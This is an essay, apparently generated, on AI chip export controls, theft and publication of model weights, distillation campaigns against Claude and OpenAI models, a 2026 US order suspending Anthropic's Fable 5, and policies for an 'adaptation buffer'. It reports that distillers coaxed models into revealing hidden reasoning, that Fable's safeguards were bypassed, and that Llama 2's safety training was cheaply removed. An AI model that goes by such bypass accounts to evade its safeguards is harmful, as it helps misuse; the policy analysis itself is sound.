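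In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire uses Huawei's lag to argue for keeping the controls. National totals support the claim that the controls still limit China's supply of chips. By Epoch's count, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Some of this gap, though nobody has a good estimate of how much, would exist without the controls because American companies have spent far more on data centres.

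China may also remain far behind Nvidia even after it can make AI chips in large numbers. CXMT, China's main memory maker, is expected to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is at most 18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028, but between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia makes now.

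## Trained models as copyable data

A company that cannot get enough chips to train a leading model may still be able to get one that someone else trained. Training turns months of work by thousands of chips into a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Someone who obtains the weights gets much of the benefit of those chips, just as developers who downloaded a network trained on Microsoft's face photographs didn't need the photographs. Once a model is trained, keeping its capabilities scarce means controlling data, which governments have rarely managed.

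Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models occupy about 1 terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive and take a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

### Published weights

Some developers release their models' weights for free. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), K3 outranked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. On the broader text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, K3 tied with Sol and beat a model that had been at the frontier weeks earlier.

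Votes on short answers may overstate a model's ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and that its preliminary score on a combined index falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

Averages over longer periods also show a short lag. In October 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months. Epoch also estimates that Chinese models, which now lead the open-weight category, have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. The second lag is probably longer because it excludes American open-weight models such as Meta's, which were ahead of the Chinese ones early in that period.

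K3 is too big for a home computer. A model's weights take up

parameters × bits per parameter / 8 bytes

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, a common format for running models, they would take up 1.4 TB. That would just fit in the memory of five Nvidia B300 chips, though an owner would want a standard eight-chip server. At about $40,000 a chip, those eight cost about $320,000, while renting enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million.

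A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at four bits each. Even so, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on one such card matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. The real delay may be longer, because small models know fewer facts than large ones and their developers often tune them for the benchmarks. But if a dangerous ability depends mainly on reasoning, a government might have only about a year between when it first appears in a large laboratory and when it can run on a home computer.

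Publication is also permanent. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe it as an irreversible spread of capability to a broad range of people, because they don't have to pay for training. Governments can still penalise the publisher. After K3 came out, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and might impose sanctions within weeks. Sanctions could discourage American companies from using K3, but could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

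### Theft and deletion

Accounts like those nuclear inspectors keep can't reveal the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the accounts still balance.

Developers can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves their networks. If only 10 GB a day can get out unnoticed, stealing a 1 TB model file takes 100 days. Compression weakens this defence, because a thief who could shrink the file tenfold without ruining the model would need only ten days. Barnett cites researchers who argue that aggressive compression makes stealing weights practical.

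Sharing weights with a small group is risky too. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public message board. Barnett thinks that authorities might be able to stop further copying if only a limited group had a model, but that they could hardly ever confirm success.

The developer itself may be hiding a copy. Ordinary training puts many copies of a model on different chips and saves many intermediate versions. A developer could extract one of them from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. Barnett concludes that nobody yet knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone. If a treaty banned a model that already existed, inspectors would therefore have to watch every group of chips large enough to run it. This is the main reason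 Barnett wants governments to prevent dangerous models from being trained.

### Distillation

A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights. It sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies object when a rival does it secretly, and during 2026 they reported that the practice was growing rapidly.

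In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to collect nearly 29 million more (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported much larger totals.

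| Anthropic's disclosure | Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April to June | Nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
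| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping months, but one is more than five times the other. Either the traffic rose steeply in the summer, or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

The most valuable material to copy is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Providers usually hide the full version, partly to prevent this kind of copying. Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all found ways to make Claude reveal its reasoning. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published by OpenAI on 30 September, describes a similar operation against OpenAI's models that had begun by early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing reasoning that should have stayed hidden, without breaking any encryption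 or reaching stored conversations.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. If so, some people who thought they were using a Chinese model were using Claude, running on American chips.

Outsiders can check very little of this. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot without offering hard evidence. Anthropic sells competing models and campaigns for chip controls, so it gains if people attribute Chinese progress to copying. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime,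 who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fake accounts.

Anthropic reports from its own experiments that training on fewer exchanges than these companies collected can significantly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. These results would make distillation a serious way around compute controls, though they come from the company making the accusation.

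Mowshowitz sees a smaller effect. He thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but is "nothing close to the whole story", since Moonshot would have distilled Claude even for a small benefit and K3 was also a bigger model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that K3 was distilled (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

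Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because copying on this scale itself takes advanced chips. A rough calculation supports only part of this. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, about 300 billion in all. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on them once would take

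6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ operations

The copying step needs few chips. At 40% of capacity, 1,000 H100s could finish it in about five days, using less than 1/500 of the compute set as the American reporting threshold. Training a good base model to copy into takes many more chips, as does reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores, so chip controls still limit both.

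### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can still cut off access to a model if the developer has kept the weights private. The United States did this in June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was available to the public.

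On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal letter followed at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

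The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's case through David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later tested eight other models on the one flaw for which Fable had written a working demonstration, and all eight could write one too. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so this ability was already available from a Chinese supplier.

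Anthropic ran those tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive outside the company, also thought the response excessive. After Anthropic showed her Amazon's report, she told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software ask every day. Neither the tests nor her opinion settles whether someone would soon have found a worse bypass, and Anthropic expects people to find broader ones eventually.

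The order ended in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune (2026)). Tech Policy Press quotes the letter, which also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was publicly available again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models.

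The settlement Anthropic described therefore covered safeguards and testing, although the order had been about nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what the company had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Other developers seem to have noticed, since OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers.

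Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only the model's answers, never its weights. Officials could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology. The essay replies that giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program does not count as an export under the rules, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. One company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later, which left the question open.

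The order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled access to the models. Prosecutors in the 1990s could not stop PGP this way because copies were already on computers abroad. The same order would also achieve little against K3. Even against a closed model, it may not gain much time. At the end of September, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). If that is right, a foreign company had a comparable product less than four months after the order.

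### What compute still limits

Having a model's weights doesn't give someone the chips to use them on a large scale. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what it takes to learn from one. If a model learned from *D* tokens, the chips that trained it could therefore write up to

3 × D tokens

in the time the training took. Consider a run of 10²⁶ operations on 29,000 H100s for 100 days, using 30 trillion tokens. Afterwards the same chips could write 900 billion tokens a day. At 50 tokens a second for each copy, that is about 200,000 copies working at once. Someone who downloads the weights and owns eight H100s could run about 60. Both figures are upper limits, because chips usually write text less efficiently than they train, but the ratio between them depends mainly on the number of chips.

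The same limit applies to long reasoning. A problem that needs 100 million tokens would take one copy 23 days at that speed. The owner of a large data centre could divide the work among thousands of copies, if the problem allows it, or try many approaches at once.

How much protection this gives depends on the harm. Sixty copies are more than enough to advise one person on one dangerous project, and they may be enough for serious crime. In its September report, Anthropic describes a criminal who broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But a government would want far more than sixty copies to attack thousands of networks at once, or to replace a laboratory's research staff.

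The difference also helps defenders. Heim and Pilz suggest that companies with the most compute could run more copies of better models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work as well in biology, where attackers may have a large advantage.

Further training of a published model can be cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with a single GPU and less than $200. A developer who publishes weights therefore can't rely on the model's refusals to prevent misuse. Making a model substantially better costs much more, and chip controls still seem to matter for that. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reports that Z.ai's next model, expected in November, may slip to 2027, and that Moonshot may go from a major release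 every six months to one every year or longer. These are forecasts from a minor news site, so they are weak evidence, but they are plausible because a developer with access to published weights or a rival's answers still needs computing power for a larger training run.

### Source code and scraped faces

Leaked weights differ from leaked source code in two ways. First, a programmer can read source code, change a line and know roughly what will happen. Weights are billions or trillions of numbers whose individual effects even their developer mostly does not understand, so changing a model's behaviour usually means training it further. Second, a program such as an encryption tool runs on almost any computer at negligible cost, while a thousand people with K3's weights would each need a server full of expensive chips, or would have to rent time on one from a company that could refuse them.

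The comparison with scraped faces also fails, because Clearview could collect its gallery from public web pages, where a closed model's weights are not available. Distillation comes closest, but it produces an imperfect copy and requires repeatedly querying the original model. The original's owner can detect unusual traffic, ban accounts or restrict the model to customers it knows. Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5, which the public cannot use.

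## What a temporary control can buy

Smuggled chips, better methods, published weights and distillation all weaken limits on compute, but each takes time. Even if a control on AI chips eventually erodes, as the limits on fast computers and satellite pictures did, it may still delay a dangerous capability by months or years. The value of that delay depends on who gets the capability first and on what defenders do before others get it too.

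### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat cheaper chips and better methods as a single improvement in what a developer gets for its money. If *i* is the amount a developer spends on training, *h* converts money into operations and *a* converts operations into performance, then

performance = a(h(i))

As *h* and *a* improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys a better model, so the biggest spenders reach levels of performance that nobody has reached before (the performance effect).

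A simple timeline shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the cost of each capability falls tenfold a year, and three developers each have a fixed training budget. At the start, capability X costs $100 million, Y costs $1 billion, and Z costs $10 billion.

| Best capability within reach | Budget of $100 million | Budget of $10 million | Budget of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | X | None of the three | None of the three |
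| After one year | Y | X | None of the three |
| After two years | Z | Y | X |

The second developer stays a year behind the first, however much both improve. When the second reaches X, the first has known about X for a year and already has Y.

A control that cut the second developer's computing power to a tenth would put it another year behind for as long as the control held. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, the same cut would add about two years, and if it fell 60-fold, the cut would add about seven months. A restriction therefore delays a developer less when progress is faster, which is probably when defenders need time most.

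The leading developer does not always reach a dangerous capability first. Some specialised biological models need little compute, so a small laboratory might build a dangerous one before any large company does. Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming that developers use only models they trained themselves, but published or stolen weights can remove the lag between the leader and everyone else. The lead also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered since. However, the largest companies have raised their spending much faster than anyone else, which lengthens the lag.

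A leading company can also overlook a dangerous ability that it doesn't test for. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to require warnings about dangerous abilities from the largest developers.

### The adaptation buffer

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During this lag, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

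Toner separates two goals that people often confuse. A government that wants to track the most advanced models can concentrate on a few enormous data centres. But it gets harder each year to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, out of everyone's hands. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Eventually officials would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

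Toner would rather use the buffer to build defences, and lengthen it where possible, than try to keep the ability scarce for good. Developers can delay open releases, and better forecasts let defenders start sooner. Suppose that a defence takes *D* years to build, the capability spreads *L* years after it first appears, and forecasters give *F* years of warning before it appears. If defenders start work as soon as the warning comes, the public is exposed for

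D − L − F years

A short delay is worth most when the defence is almost ready. With a one-year lag, no warning and a defence that takes 18 months, the exposure lasts six months, and a control that added six months to the lag would remove it completely. If the defence takes ten years, the same control only shortens the exposure from nine years to eight and a half.

Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. Several threats could arrive within a few years, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

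### Patching software

The first large trial of the idea came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Anthropic explained that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. By late May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them.

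The buffer lasted roughly half a year. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai at first restricted it to selected security partners, but by October anyone could download the weights. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the lag in the title. Earlier open models had been four to seven months behind in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which it describes in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

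Defenders used that half-year unevenly. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 37,966 flaws reported in open-source software by 2 November. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed, only 15 of those since early September. Some reports were also poor. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six, all of low severity.

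These counts miss much of the work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

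Organisations with many paid staff probably made good use of the buffer, while small open-source projects probably benefited much less. The bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them, much as it once moved from obtaining virus samples to ordering DNA. A longer delay would not help the small projects much unless someone also paid people to check reports and write fixes.

Users then have to receive the fix. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong, and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that an open-weight model could do this before the update reached users. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt this is fast enough.

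*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that exploited a new kind of weakness. The agency attributed the increase to hacking tools combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, so open weights were only part of the cause.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. After a burst of critical flaws in October, he was more nervous but still expected a damaging period of turbulence rather than a collapse (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Nobody knows how much worse the autumn would have been without the earlier patching.

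### Defending against biological misuse

Biology is harder to defend than software because nobody can send the population an update. Attackers may also have a lasting advantage. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a poison designed by a somewhat weaker one.

Toner's suggestions include antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring for outbreaks. Such projects can take far longer than the buffer lasts. The new American rule on screening DNA orders, for example, takes full effect 25 years after the poliovirus work that served as a warning. A control that adds one more year makes little difference when a defence takes that long.

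But not everyone who obtains a model can immediately use it to cause harm. Most novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues failed with or without AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should strengthen their defences at the steps that remain difficult. They could screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also work against an attacker who used no AI.

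Forecasts can also give more warning than the lag between models does. Toner thought in 2025 that models able to help novices make known pathogens were already clearly foreseeable. Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit that summer, so the warning may have come early, giving defenders more time. If attackers have a lasting advantage, Heim and Pilz want governments to be able to delay the capability's spread substantially, including by tightening control of access to compute.

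### Barnett's irreversible losses

Defences can catch up with some dangers, but other changes might leave a government unable to restrain AI at all. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes 15 such pathways in four groups and rates how reversible each would be.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
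| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | People defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI or heavier use of inference | Training across many sites; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate by itself | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; changes in the balance of power | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

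The pathways can also make one another worse. For example, better algorithms matter more if many chips are already where no government can find them.

Barnett's ratings are judgements, but the first column fits the earlier cases, where nobody managed to recall PGP or the photographs in MS-Celeb-1M. The last column may be too hopeful. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite distrusting each other, but Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites for more than a year.

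Barnett makes five main proposals:

- track existing chips, fight smuggling and build location checks into new chips that owners can't switch off;
- keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places;
- develop monitoring that can tell training from inference;
- make developers report their models' abilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect whistleblowers;
- begin talks between the United States and China, perhaps by exchanging the locations of major data centres.

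Barnett presents these as fairly cheap preparations, not a halt to AI development. Nobody can identify a point of no return beforehand, so Barnett wants governments to act early. Acting early is reasonable when the measures are cheap. But the same argument would apply in any year, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend or when it could safely relax.

Toner and Barnett disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly worry about different dangers. Toner's argument covers people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to systems that escape human control. Barnett worries about both. If a mistake could be permanent, the formula for exposure no longer helps, because no later defence will end the exposure. A control is then valuable because it leaves governments able to stop.

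### Designing rules that will erode

Earlier controls suggest several ways to write compute rules for a field that keeps changing. All of them have costs.

Officials could review numerical limits on fixed dates. Without such reviews, a limit can stay frozen for years, as the computer limit did in the 1990s. The EU can change its 10²⁵ threshold, but Ansari notes that the AI Act has no automatic formula for doing so. Regular reviews need staff and good data, make it harder for companies to plan, and give lobbyists a new opportunity each time. Even a yearly review might be too slow, since at the fastest estimated rate the compute needed for a capability falls almost eightfold in six months.

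A test of foreign availability, like the one behind the satellite tiers, would require officials to check whether buyers could get comparable chips elsewhere in sufficient quantity. Toner told 80,000 Hours that chip companies argued China would offer the United Arab Emirates the same deal if the United States refused to sell. She agreed with the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that China could not make the chips. Under a formal test, the companies would have to support their claim with evidence, and Huawei's small output would hardly count as sufficient. The government would need to keep its market information current, which it failed to do for years with satellite images of Israel. It would also have to count American chips already abroad, which a test of foreign products alone would miss.

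Automatic expiry, as in the satellite rules, suits limits that will soon be out of date anyway, such as the performance level at which officials now consider chips for export to China. It works poorly for limits on EUV machines, because ASML has no competitor. Buyers might also wait for a limit to expire. Officials could reduce that risk by having a simpler permanent rule take effect when it does.

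Controls on the inputs that are hardest to replace, currently lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, last longer than controls on finished chips. Barnett would allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections later. Dutch and South Korean companies would bear much of the cost. Keeping production concentrated also keeps everyone dependent on a few factories, many of them in Taiwan.

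Chip registration works best if it starts before the chips spread. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, a register that covers only new chips will, after *t* years, include this share of all the AI computing power ever sold:

1 − 1/2.5^t

The register would cover 60% of the chip stock after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. Chips sold before the register began would remain outside it, and each year of delay would make that unregistered stock 2.5 times as large.

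In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Each new chip would carry a second processor that could prove what the chip had been doing, and inspectors would watch production for tampering. If they examined one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered devices. Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but expect the system to cover the most powerful models. The system would be expensive, and its operators would learn a great deal about who is computing and where.

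### The case against denial

Denial, which means trying to keep a capability out of people's hands, gives power to whoever decides who may have it. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent from large cloud companies, which are easier to monitor. This would make those companies more powerful, even though Barnett also lists the influence of AI companies as a threat to future restraint.

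Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about state power. They consider chip export controls a modest measure, but estimate that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would gain a few months at most. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, and perhaps license each release. They think officials would then ask for more powers with each new technology. One of their examples is a 1995 bill, written after the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

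Surveillance would also have to expand as compute requirements fell. If better methods cut them tenfold a year, a capability that takes 29,000 H100s to train today would take only 29 after three years. Inspectors who started with a few dozen huge data centres would end up checking universities, small companies and some private homes.

Export controls also cost the controlling country sales and can strengthen foreign competitors, as the encryption rules did. This objection is strongest when competitors can almost make the product already. It applies less to lithography, where China's main obstacle is the difficulty of the technology rather than a lack of customers.

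Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could take down major websites. Companies and governments responded with better software, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Even before language models arrived, automated tools were far better than human researchers at finding flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders knew their own systems better and used them to greater effect.

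Resilience has problems too, because it depends on many organisations doing their part, including hospitals and schools with little money for security. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has been bad at this kind of coordination. This autumn's backlog of unfixed flaws is further evidence that finding flaws does not ensure that they get fixed.

Adapting to advanced AI is compatible with restricting access to it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recommend adaptation as a complement to limits on how AI spreads, and two of them, Heim and Anderljung, also helped write the case for compute governance. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help for a short time, but warn that a government that relies mainly on denying access will suffer more when a breakthrough makes dangerous models cheap, because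 it will have prepared less. To guard against this, officials could publish an estimate of how long each control will last and the defences they intend to have ready by then.
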